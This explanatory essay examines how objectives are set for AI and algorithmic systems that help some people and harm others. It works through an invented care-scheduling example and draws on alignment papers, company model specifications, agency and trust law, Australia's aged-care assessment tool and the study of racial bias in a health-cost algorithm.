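# Setting Objectives for an AI System That Helps Some People and Harms Others

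## What it means to set an objective for several parties

Setting an objective for an AI system means deciding what the system should achieve and expressing that in a form that steers it. The objective can be a formula that the system maximises, a reward that shapes its behaviour in training, or a written specification of how it should act. When the system affects only one person, setting an objective is difficult mainly because people struggle to say what they want, and struggle more to say it so that a machine acts on it correctly. Many deployed systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, decides on loans or plans carers' rounds, affect many people who never chose them, and an action that helps one of these people often leaves another worse off.

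Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, classified delegation to AI by how many people, or institutions acting as one person, give a task to how many systems. They observed that much of the technical safety work up to then concerned the simpler case of one person and one system, perhaps because making a system do what even a single human wants was still hard in many domains. They did not expect that arrangement to last for powerful systems. Outsiders have a strong motive to seek a share of control over systems with so much impact, and the creators themselves may disagree about how to use them once they work.

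A *stakeholder* is anyone whose life the system's actions make better or worse, whether or not they use it. A *principal* is a party whose instructions the system should follow, such as the company that operates it or the person typing into it. A *third party* is a stakeholder who gives the system no instructions. Usage varies, and in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) counts affected people among the principals. He divides principals into "shareholders", who build, run, regulate or use a system, and "stakeholders", who live with its effects. The two groups often overlap, and LaCroix expects the most consequential failures where they do not.

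### An invented example: scheduling home-care visits

Suppose a care agency uses an AI system to plan home visits to 100 people who need help with washing, meals and medicines. Sixty (group A) live close together in a town, thirty (group B) live in its suburbs, and ten (group C) live in outlying villages. The system can follow one of three policies for planning the rounds. Policy P cuts the long drives and uses most of the saved hours in town. Policy Q leaves the village rounds as they are and makes smaller savings elsewhere. Policy R gives everyone a modest improvement.

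A person's *welfare* is a number for how well off they are under a given policy. The table gives the change in welfare per person compared with today's service.

| Policy | Group A (60 people) | Group B (30 people) | Group C (10 people) | Average over all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +4 | +1 | −6 | +2.1 |
| Q | +2 | +2 | 0 | +1.8 |
| R | +1 | +1.5 | +1 | +1.15 |

The average for P is (60 × 4 + 30 × 1 − 10 × 6) ÷ 100 = 2.1, the best of the three. P also leaves each of the ten people in group C six points worse off than they are now, which the average alone does not show.

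No policy is best for everybody, because group A does best under P, group B under Q and group C under R. Even R, which leaves nobody worse off than today, gives each person in group A three points less than P would. Whether that shortfall counts as a harm depends on the baseline, the situation from which one measures gains and losses. To decide, the agency needs an *aggregation rule*, a procedure that turns many people's welfare or preferences into a single choice. One such rule is to pick the policy with the highest average. There are many others, and some of them lead to a policy other than P.

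In this story the agency is the only principal. Although the service exists for the hundred people who receive visits, they are third parties as well as stakeholders, because none of them instructs the system. The carers who drive the rounds are also stakeholders, but the table leaves them out, as the agency's planners might, and leaving them out is a decision about whose interests count.

### Serving the operator and serving everyone affected

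If the agency wants the highest average and the system follows P, the agency has got what it asked for. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call this *direct alignment*, meaning that the system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whatever it does to other parties. *Social alignment* requires goals consistent with the broader goals of society, and so takes into account the welfare of everybody the system affects. The two differ in how they treat externalities, which are effects on people who did not agree to them and whom the beneficiary does not compensate. The six points that each person in group C loses under P are an externality of the agency's choice. We therefore can't say whether the scheduling system is aligned without saying with whom. LaCroix makes the same point about alignment in general, that a system can be well aligned relative to one principal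 while being misaligned relative to another.

The two kinds of failure can look identical from outside. In one of Korinek and Balwit's examples, a developer named Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise the time and attention that people give to a social network, and the model also makes its users more politically polarised. In one version, Mark is dismayed because he cares about polarisation and had simply given the system too narrow a goal. That is a failure of direct alignment. In the other version, he learns of the polarisation and changes nothing, and the failure is social. Only Mark's wishes differ between the two versions, and the remedy depends on them. Better engineering will help only if he wants a different result. If he is indifferent, Korinek and Balwit turn to social norms, laws, taxes and rules imposed on AI systems directly. The care agency could be in either position.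 Its planners may never have noticed the villages, or they may have noticed and decided that the average mattered more.

Social alignment allows some people to lose. A firm whose AI system wins customers from a rival imposes a large externality on that rival, and most people accept this as ordinary competition. On Korinek and Balwit's account, a system that creates a great deal of value and displaces some jobs may be well worth having. They ask that the balance of good and bad effects be the one society would choose. So the definition does not by itself rule out P. To judge P, we have to find out what society would choose, which is difficult.

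In Korinek and Balwit's idealised benchmark, society has a complete ranking of all the options. A *social welfare function* can express that ranking by giving each option a score. The utilitarian version adds up everyone's welfare with equal weight, while the version associated with the philosopher John Rawls counts only the welfare of the person who is worst off. Korinek and Balwit do not think the benchmark is attainable. They cite the economist Kenneth Arrow, who showed in 1950 that no general method turns individual rankings into a complete and rational social ranking unless one person dictates it. They fall back on a partial ranking, which covers only the choices on which people agree or very nearly agree. A system counts as socially aligned if it never contradicts that partial ranking.

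If people judge by their own welfare, the three groups do not all agree on how to rank any pair of policies. They come closest on Q over R, which 90 of the 100 people prefer. The ten who disagree are group C, the villages. Lowering the requirement from unanimity to nine in ten would therefore rank Q above R by overruling the villages, but it would not settle the choice between P and Q.

This is a little unfair to the proposal, since people's views about what is right may converge more than their interests do. Korinek and Balwit give saving lives and not actively discriminating against minorities as examples of near-agreement. Many people in group A might well say that ten villagers should not be made worse off to give group A longer visits, though somebody would have to ask them. Critch and Krueger suggest a different way around disagreement. They expect stakeholders with diverse values to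 agree more easily on what counts as misaligned than on what counts as aligned, because nearly everyone can recognise some outcomes as worse than the status quo. That works well for catastrophes, but none of P, Q and R is a catastrophe, and P is better than the status quo for ninety people.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the company's written specification of how its models should behave. It states that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, which its models should not pursue autonomously. Models should instead follow a "chain of command", which ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, within a small set of hard rules that neither developers nor users can override. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, the corresponding document for the Claude models, names as principals Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the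 users. It places safety and ethics above helpfulness to operators and users when these conflict, but as part of an overall weighing rather than a strict order. The models should also balance helping the people they work with against avoiding broader harms.

OpenAI's reason for its choice is also an objection to building social alignment into a model. If the company trained models to obey or refuse instructions according to its own view of the social good, it would be deciding moral questions for a very large number of people. Korinek and Balwit likewise warn that an operator who sincerely tries to serve society, but mistakes what society wants, becomes a dictator. The objection is serious for a general-purpose assistant, which can leave most moral choices to its user. It has less force against the scheduler, which has to draw up some set of rounds for tomorrow. Deferring to the agency's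 instructions is itself a way of choosing among P, Q and R. Hard rules do not help much either. A request for help in making a bomb clearly breaks one, but someone has to judge whether it is acceptable to take six points each from ten people in order to give four each to sixty.

### How an objective gets into a system

A scheduling program's objective can be written as an explicit formula. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots and most AI agents, usually instill much of the objective through training. The best-known method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes in three steps. Developers first train a model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences, typically by asking people which of several outputs for the same request is better, and use these comparisons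 to train a second model, the *reward model*, which gives any output a score that predicts how much people would like it. Finally, they score the first model's outputs with the reward model and adjust the first model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score is at best a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what matters, so developers have to limit this adjustment to prevent scores from rising at the expense of quality. RLHF dominated this stage of training in early 2023, but it is now one of several methods, including training on example answers and on problems whose solutions a computer can check.

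Developers also use written specifications in training. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's models use the principles in the company's constitution to critique and revise their own responses during training, so the company does not rely solely on human feedback. The people who write the constitution therefore do part of the work that human raters do in RLHF.

### The steps of the work

Korinek and Balwit divide alignment into determining a goal, conveying it to the system and getting the system to carry it out. Determining the goal takes more steps when there are several parties. Someone has to decide whose interests count, measure how each policy affects those people, find out what they want, and choose an aggregation rule. They also have to consider whether moral rules, such as a ban on harming one person to help others, limit which policies can be chosen. After that, someone has to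 train the system and audit what each group actually gets. A conflict between the parties can be resolved in one side's favour at almost any of these steps without anyone having decided that it should be.

The choice of metric can favour one policy before anyone has considered group C. If the agency rates policies by the number of visits its carers complete per day, P comes out ahead, because village visits involve long drives and cutting them raises the count. LaCroix gives a real example. Predictive policing systems are meant to help reduce crime, but nobody can observe future crime, so developers train them on past arrests. Arrest records reflect where the police have been at least as much as where crimes happen. Neighbourhoods that were heavily policed in the past therefore still look dangerous and receive even more patrols. The residents harmed by this have the least access to ways of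 correcting the system.

The choice of whom to ask matters just as much. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe using RLHF to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 40 contractors, most of them English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The contractors followed the researchers' instructions. Most of the requests they worked on came from OpenAI's customers. For much of the project, the company admitted these customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences. They listed the wider population among the stakeholders, and thought it impossible to train a system that matches everyone's preferences at once.

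The care agency could accidentally make the pool even narrower. If it collects ratings through a phone app that nobody in the villages uses, its data cover only the ninety people in groups A and B and leave out everyone who loses. P averages +3.0 among those ninety and Q averages +2.0, so P's lead grows from 0.3 points to 1 point.

Software can build in an aggregation rule that nobody has discussed. A dashboard that ranks policies by average welfare, for example, applies the rule that favours P, while a rule against making anyone worse off than today would have excluded P. In *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, Zhou, Chen and He (2026) object to single scores because a weighted sum lets a large enough gain elsewhere make up for any loss, and some losses, such as a breach of privacy, should not be traded in this way. They want developers to decide which objectives apply, which of them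 are fixed limits and whose interests count before optimising begins. Otherwise a system can be useful to its user while putting third parties who are absent from the conversation at risk. They accept single scores for tasks such as writing code that must pass a test, where the goal is clear and the trade-offs are legitimate.

Even when every group is consulted, training can favour the majority's choice. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but because of cost, most comparisons went to a single contractor, so the data often could not show where people disagreed. Suppose the agency trained a reward model in the same way, by asking recipients drawn at random from all three groups whether they preferred P or Q. About six answers in ten would favour P, because group A makes up 60 of the 100 recipients. A single reward model fitted to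 those answers would score P above Q, and the system would learn to follow P. The other four answers in ten would look like noise, although they came from people with a consistent reason to object. They also would not distinguish a villager who would lose six points from a suburban resident who would gain one point less. An audit that reported results by group would reveal the difference, but only after the ten villagers had lived with the new rounds.

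## Deciding whose interests count

The carers may be missing from the care agency's table only because its software held records of clients, not carers. In a *stakeholder impact assessment*, developers decide deliberately whose interests count. Before designing a system, they list the people it will affect, estimate what each stands to gain or lose, and decide what say each will have.

*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) describes how to design AI systems for organisations with fiduciary duties, which are legal duties of loyalty and care towards people who depend on them. The designer first identifies the setting in which the system will work and the people it must serve, then assesses those people's best interests and, if there are many of them, combines the interests. Benthall and Shekman note that deciding whom to serve is not a technical question,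 although the technical design depends on the answer.

### Listing the parties

Planners can draw up the list by tracing each policy's effects outwards from the system. The carers belong on it because policy P cuts their long drives, as do a daughter who does the washing when a village visit disappears and somebody on the waiting list who might get the hours that P saves. A workable place to stop is the point beyond which nobody could predict any difference between the policies. An agency might reasonably stop sooner, but it should then record whom it left off.

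The planners separate principals from third parties by asking whose instructions the system must act on. Someone can use the system without being a principal. Suppose a carer types in that a client has fallen and needs a longer visit. If the system may ignore her request, she has only supplied data, and the agency is still the sole principal.

A group needs to be split when a policy affects its members very differently. Suppose the planners had combined the suburbs and the villages into one group, "outside town". Under P, thirty of those forty people gain a point each and ten lose six each. The average is a loss of 0.75 points, which makes P look like a mild inconvenience. Sorting people by district reveals the ten who lose heavily here, but it wouldn't if P mainly hurt people who live alone, wherever they live. The planners therefore have to look at who loses before they settle on the groups.

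The next step is to decide what standing each party has. A *vote* is a say in the choice itself. A *weight* sets how much a person's gains and losses count when someone else chooses. A *protected minimum* limits how badly the choice may treat a person, however much others gain. A party can have several of these or none. A rival agency that loses clients through ordinary competition would usually have none, so its interests would not count in the decision. In the example so far, each recipient has a weight of one and no vote.

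### How much each person should count

The table gives the weighted average change in welfare under each policy, for four ways of counting the same hundred people.

| How people count | P | Q | R | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every person equally | +2.1 | +1.8 | +1.15 | P |
| Every group equally | −0.33 | +1.33 | +1.17 | Q |
| Villagers double | +1.36 | +1.64 | +1.14 | Q |
| Villagers not at all | +3.0 | +2.0 | +1.17 | P |

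If each person has equal weight, nobody has to explain why one recipient counts for more than another, and no group can gain by redrawing its boundaries. However, sixty moderate gains can then outweigh ten serious losses. Giving each group equal weight avoids that result, but it gives each villager six times the weight of a townsperson, and the outcome depends on who draws the groups. If the town registered as four neighbourhoods, P would again score higher, by 1.83 to 1.67.

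If the welfare numbers are accurate, weighting people by their stake counts the stake twice. The reason for weighting is that someone who may go without her medicines should count for more than someone who may get a longer chat. But accurate numbers already include this difference, because a missed dose lowers welfare by more points than a short chat does.

Stake weights are more useful with votes. In a straight vote between P and Q, P wins by 60 to 40. If each vote is instead weighted by the number of points the voter stands to gain or lose, the town's votes for P count for 120 (60 × 2), while the votes for Q count for 30 from the suburbs (30 × 1) and 60 from the villages (10 × 6). P still wins, by 120 to 90. That 30-point margin, divided among 100 people, equals P's lead of 0.3 in average welfare, so voting by stake gives the same result as the equal-weight average. This method could help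 an agency that has votes but no welfare figures, though every voter would then have a reason to exaggerate their stake.

A planner who wants to protect the villagers therefore needs another reason to give them extra weight. Perhaps they have no other provider, or perhaps a loss matters more than a gain of the same size. Q overtakes P once a villager counts for more than 1.5 times as much as anybody else, while R overtakes Q only above 7.5. The choice between P and Q can therefore depend on whether the right figure is 1.4 or 1.6, and few people have firm views on that. This is one reason to prefer a protected minimum, which requires deciding only what losses are unacceptable.

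One reason to put principals first is that a system ought to work for somebody, just as a person who hires a negotiator does not want one who gives the other side equal weight. Principals also usually pay for the system, can correct it, and can answer for it in court. The system may have plenty of information about what its principal wants and almost none about people who are absent. These are good reasons when the principal is deciding about its own affairs, as when the care agency chooses its vans. But whether a villager gets help with her medicines is not the agency's own affair, so the priority given to the agency there needs an outside check, such as a regulator or a contract with whoever funds the visits.

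### What OpenAI and Anthropic give third parties

Both companies put principals first. OpenAI's chain of command ranks developers, who correspond to Anthropic's operators, above users. Anthropic also usually trusts operators more than users, but does not treat that order as strict. It lets operators restrict what a Claude model does for users, but forbids them to turn the model against those users' basic interests.

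Neither ranking includes third parties. Both companies want a model to treat instructions it reads in an email or a web page as information rather than as commands. This determines whose instructions count, but a model's actions can still harm people who cannot instruct it.

The companies differ more over a request that would harm somebody outside the conversation. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the model should follow such a request unless it falls into a category that requires a refusal or a safer, partial answer. Anthropic also has a few absolute prohibitions, but for most requests, under its constitution, the model should use judgement, weighing how likely and how severe the harm is, how many people it would reach and whether they consented to the risk. Anthropic includes not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf among the standards of a conscientious professional.

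Suppose a planner at the care agency asks an assistant to draft letters telling the ten villagers that their visits will get shorter. This breaks no prohibition, so a model that follows OpenAI's specification should write the letters. A Claude model should weigh the villagers' loss, but it would probably write the letters too, perhaps with a comment, because the decision is lawful and the agency is responsible for it. Weighing harms can cover ones that nobody thought to prohibit, but it also makes the model harder to predict, both for the operator and for anyone who hopes the model will protect them.

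### Agents, trustees and strangers

The word "principal" comes from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies this law to AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. It cites the definition in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of American agency law, under which an agency relationship arises when one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other agrees to do so.

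An agent can have more than one principal. The Restatement requires an agent who acts for both sides of a deal to tell each side about the other, disclose the facts that would affect their judgement, and deal fairly with both. OpenAI's chain of command instead resolves conflicts between developer and user by ranking them. The legal rule would suit an assistant that two business partners share, but it does not protect the villagers, because they never appointed the scheduler and cannot direct it.

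Trust law comes closer to their position. A trustee manages property for beneficiaries who may never have chosen the trustee and generally cannot give orders. When beneficiaries' interests conflict, the trustee owes them a duty of impartiality. Benthall and Shekman explain that neither self-interest nor favouritism may influence how the trustee balances those interests, but the trustee need not treat everyone equally. Company directors have a similar duty towards different classes of shareholder, and may change the weight they give each class as circumstances change.

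If the care agency were a trustee, a court would ask why it chose P. If the agency chose P to cut its own fuel bill, it would be acting in its own interest and breaching its duty. If it chose P for the higher average, the decision would be impartial and easier to defend, but each villager would still lose six points. Requiring impartiality therefore rules out some bad reasons for choosing a set of weights, but it doesn't determine which weights are right.

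The law imposes fiduciary duties where one party has power over another and no contract could cover everything the stronger party might do. That describes an elderly person and her care agency well, but it is a poor fit for strangers, such as a villager the agency declined to take on or a neighbour who ends up doing a client's shopping after a visit is dropped. The agency owes neither of them a special duty of loyalty. Extending the duty to everyone would not help much, since an agency that owed loyalty to both sides of every conflict would owe each side little more than fairness.

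Strangers have to rely on regulation and the ordinary law of negligence and discrimination. An agent who wrongfully injures a stranger is liable even if the principal ordered the act. Software cannot pay damages, so a company or a person has to be liable for the injuries an AI system wrongfully causes. Kolt warns that monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of controlling agents, may not work on systems that act at great speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret. He argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to make such systems visible to outsiders and to assign liability for what they do.

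### The Australian home-care assessment tool

Australia's Support at Home programme, which began in November 2025, pays for care that lets older people stay out of nursing homes. A human assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then sets the funding level, and another sets the priority category, which affects how long the person waits. According to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, the eight funding levels range from about 10,700 to 78,100 Australian dollars a year. A result one level too low can cost a person between 5,300 and 20,000 dollars a year.

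The federal health department says the tool is not AI, because it applies fixed rules that the government has written into regulations (HelloCare, 2025). This makes little difference to the question of standing, because a formula has an objective, just as a trained model does, and somebody still has to decide who may contest its results.

Official guidance from May 2025 let assessors accept or adjust the tool's result, but the government later removed that power. Aged Care Guide reported evidence from a Senate hearing that the government consulted neither care providers nor consumer advocates first. The department is now the tool's only principal. Assessors use the tool every day and give it data but no instructions. They still help to prepare the person's support plan and approve some services, as Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* describes, but only within the limits set by the result. The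 formula determines how much weight older people's interests carry, and they may ask for a review afterwards.

On 26 October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published a report finding that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes him as saying that "a reasonable person would, in my view, lack confidence" in its fairness and consistency. The department had given the public the impression that it had tested and consulted on the current model. Anderson concluded that the testing and consultation concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, and that there had been no meaningful consultation on the model in use, according to UA.News's *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which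 relayed The Guardian's reporting.

*Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the department defended itself by citing 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, which it used to revise the funding algorithm. This work may well have improved the questions, but it is weaker evidence about a rule that no assessor can override, because guidance from May 2025, near the end of that period, still allowed adjustments. The assessments were also not a form of consultation, since people answered questions about their ability to do things like wash and dress, not about whether a formula should make the final decision.

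Nobody has established how often the tool's results are wrong. Orange City Life reported that Anderson considered many outcomes inappropriate, but EconoTimes noted that his investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct or measure an error rate. Aged Care Guide reported that reviewers upheld 92 results and changed or set aside 132, nearly three in five of those they ruled on. People who ask for a review have more reason than most to think their result is wrong, so this share cannot be applied to everyone the tool assessed. Another 215 people withdrew their requests, and 102 requests failed for lack of legal standing.

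The way the designers built the tool also gives reason for doubt. They relied on experts' estimates of how much support a person would need, given the answers to the assessment. Hindustan Times explains that the better method is to follow many people and check which levels of care lead to good results. No public evidence shows that anyone did this. The tool also combines eleven separate assessments, each with its own error rate, and the errors compound.

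One family complained to the ombudsman that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease and substantial needs, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. As Social Mag points out, a single complaint cannot show how well the system works overall. But even an assessor who agreed with the family would have had no authority to change her priority.

The department defends the tool by arguing that money is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently and fairly. This argument has more merit than its critics tend to allow. About 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, according to *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, a report by the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO). When an assessor raises funding for someone they have met, people in the queue whom they have not met may wait longer. A fixed rule can protect those people from an assessor's sympathy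 for the person in the room. The ombudsman also found that the department had not checked whether all assessors had the clinical qualifications they needed, which is a reason to be cautious about trusting their judgement over the formula.

These arguments support controlling overrides. The department could require written reasons, have a second clinician check them, and watch for assessors who make exceptions more often for some groups than others. The arguments less clearly justify banning overrides completely, or doing so without asking the people who provide and receive the care.

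On 6 October the department published information about the funding algorithm. Anderson welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results. He also found that the department had not followed two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme that miscalculated people's debts to the government. They called for a clear route to review, with plain-language explanations and published rules, and for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. LaCroix distinguishes failures caused by a badly chosen objective, by missing information, and by serving some parties at others' expense, and argues that fixing one does not guarantee fixing the others. Publication helps with missing information, but even if the formula were fully public, an assessor who could show how it produced a bad result would still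 have to let that result stand.

Anderson therefore recommended changing the law so that the officials who make assessment decisions could substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The department noted the recommendation without adopting it, and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. The government expects to open a route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and has promised an independent review of both algorithms in the first half of that year. Opposition senator Anne Ruston has proposed a bill that would restore assessors' discretion. HelloCare (2026) reported that the bill would also let everyone assessed since November 2025 ask for a new assessment. In an interim report that Yesil Science covered in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026), a Senate committee called for immediate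 legislation to allow overrides.

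## Measuring benefit and harm

After deciding whose interests count, planners must estimate how much each policy helps or hurts those people. The care agency's table takes welfare numbers as given, but nobody can observe welfare directly, so planners use a proxy, such as hours of care, money spent or a satisfaction rating. They also choose a baseline for measuring gains and losses. The choice of proxy or baseline can hide a group's loss even when every figure is correct.

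### Predicting cost in place of need

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and additional appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, these tools score roughly 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used. Unusually for outside researchers, they had the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective, as well as the patients' later medical records.

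The main sample included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those who scored above the 55th.

The algorithm's stated purpose was to find people with complex health needs. It used a year of insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict how much the patient's care would cost in the following year. Cost looked like a sensible proxy for need because sicker people generally receive more care, insurers already record what that care costs, and the programmes were partly meant to save money.

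To find out whether patients with the same score were equally sick, Obermeyer and colleagues counted the active chronic conditions, such as diabetes and heart failure, of Black and White patients at each score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse test results for blood pressure, blood sugar, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia than White patients with the same score, so the gap did not come only from how doctors recorded diagnoses.

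The algorithm predicted cost well for both groups. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues cite research on other obstacles to care, including transport, demands from jobs and child care, discrimination, and mistrust of the health system. Because less was spent on Black patients who were equally sick, an accurate forecast of cost necessarily understated their need.

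The researchers then simulated a selection without this gap. They swapped White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients among those the hospital would put forward automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) attribute that whole rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. But the simulation used patients' actual health, which cannot be known in advance. Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new models that differed only in the quantity they predicted, and the effect was smaller. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% of scores.

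| Quantity predicted | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Proportion who were Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The model became better at finding sick patients but worse at finding expensive ones. The number of chronic conditions is still a proxy for illness, because a condition enters the records only after somebody diagnoses it. People with poor access to doctors can therefore look healthier than they are.

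Doctors corrected very little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. Their share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been enrolled at random, and 26.9% if those with the most predicted chronic conditions had been chosen. This is relevant to the Australian dispute about overrides, because an assessor with discretion can correct a result that is plainly wrong for the person she is assessing but may never notice a bias that runs through all the results.

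The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers kept the inputs and training process but replaced the cost target with an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

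The care agency could make the same mistake by forecasting each client's need from the hours of care she received last year. A villager who went without visits because no carer could reach her would appear to need little help, and the agency would then schedule less care for her.

### Health care since 2019

Obermeyer and colleagues were setting up an unpaid collaboration with the manufacturer when they published, and hoped that a later version of the product would use a better predictor. Other researchers have since developed ways to check a target before deploying a model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents one such method, AEquity. Its developers tried it on the same choice among total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. They reported that the records of 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, were enough to identify the least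 biased target. If that holds elsewhere, even a fairly small hospital could test a target on its own patients.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to the care-management case to examine which inputs a model should use when its target is a proxy. Extra inputs can do harm. For instance, distance from a hospital might improve a forecast of spending because people who live far away get less care when they are ill, but a model that uses distance would rate those people as less needy.

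Health care organizations still predict patients' costs. An insurer's comment in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* describes algorithms in almost every part of its business, including care management. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* describes later models for patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes. The researchers checked the cost forecasts for bias by comparing predicted with actual costs for each racial and ethnic group. The algorithm from the 2019 study would have come close to passing that check, because it forecast costs about equally well for both races. The researchers also compared error rates between groups for predicted hospital and emergency visits, but visits depend on access to care as well as on need.

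Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to name the proxies in a system and explain why each one represents the system's goal. Someone would then have had to justify using cost as a measure of need, though this would not guarantee a better proxy.

### Need, outcome or improvement

Even with a perfect measure of welfare, a designer must choose whether to measure it before help is given, afterwards, or as the change between the two. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2022) describes institutions that allocate scarce resources in each of these ways. Transplant programmes often give organs to the sickest patients, who have the lowest welfare beforehand. Some selective schools admit the pupils who will do best afterwards, even if the school contributes little to their success. Wartime medics treat the people who will benefit most from treatment, passing over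 those who would recover anyway and those they cannot save.

These aims require different data. Hospitals use a score called MELD to measure how severe a patient's liver disease is, which describes need before a transplant. To estimate improvement, they would also have to predict how the same patient would do with and without the organ. The care-management programmes skipped this step by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. That may be right, but a score for need cannot be used to test it. The care agency's table, by contrast, records only changes, so nobody can tell from it which group is worst off today.

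### Choosing a baseline

Compared with today's service, Q harms nobody. But R would have given each villager a point, so every member of group C is one point worse off under Q than under R, the best policy available to them. The next table shows which groups appear to lose under three baselines, and how many points each member loses.

| Baseline | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's service | C loses 6 | Nobody loses | Nobody loses |
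| Policy R | B loses 0.5, C loses 7 | C loses 1 | Nobody loses |
| Each group's best policy | B loses 1, C loses 7 | A loses 2, C loses 1 | A loses 3, B loses 0.5 |

Measuring harm against each group's best policy does little for the villagers, although it sounds like the most demanding standard. Every policy now harms somebody, and the losses add up to 100 points under P, 130 under Q and 195 under R, which makes P the least harmful. Because each group's best is a fixed number, the policy with the highest total welfare always has the smallest total loss. An agency that minimised these losses would therefore be maximising average welfare.

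Today's service has a different weakness as a baseline because it may not last. Suppose two drivers are about to retire and, without the new system, each villager would lose seven points next year. The agency could honestly report that P leaves each villager six points worse off than today, or one point better off than they would otherwise be.

The agency could also create a favourable baseline. If it cut village visits in spring by enough to lower group C's figure by six points, then installed the scheduler in autumn, P would show no loss for group C. The agency's funder could prevent this by fixing the baseline and its date before anyone compares policies.

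### Formal definitions of harm

The most widely accepted philosophical definition says that an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula. They choose a default action, such as giving no treatment, and a *utility*, a number for how good an outcome is for the person. The harm is the amount by which she would have been better off under the default, or zero if she would not have been. Since nobody knows for certain what would have happened, they average over the possibilities:

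harm = average of max(0, utility under the default − utility under the action)

Benefit is calculated with the same formula as harm, but with the two utilities swapped. An action's expected advantage over the default always equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm.

Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A mild drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. A drastic drug cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either drug, 80% of patients survive, which is 30 percentage points more than without treatment. The mild drug has a benefit of 0.3 and, because it kills nobody, a harm of zero. The drastic drug has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1, or one patient in ten, because half of the patients it kills would have recovered without it.

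Survival rates alone cannot distinguish the two drugs, because nobody sees the same patient both treated and untreated. Calculating the harm requires a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each variable depends on its causes. When the model is unknown, Richens and colleagues can still calculate an upper limit on the harm.

The same subtraction works for the care agency if we average over the hundred recipients. Measured from today's service, P has an average benefit of 2.7 points and an average harm of 0.6, for a net benefit of 2.1. Q has a benefit of 1.8 and no harm. With R as the baseline, P's harm rises to 0.85 and Q's to 0.1, but P's net benefit is still 0.3 points higher than Q's. The choice of baseline therefore makes no difference if the agency compares only average net benefit, but it matters if the agency gives harm extra weight or sets a limit on it.

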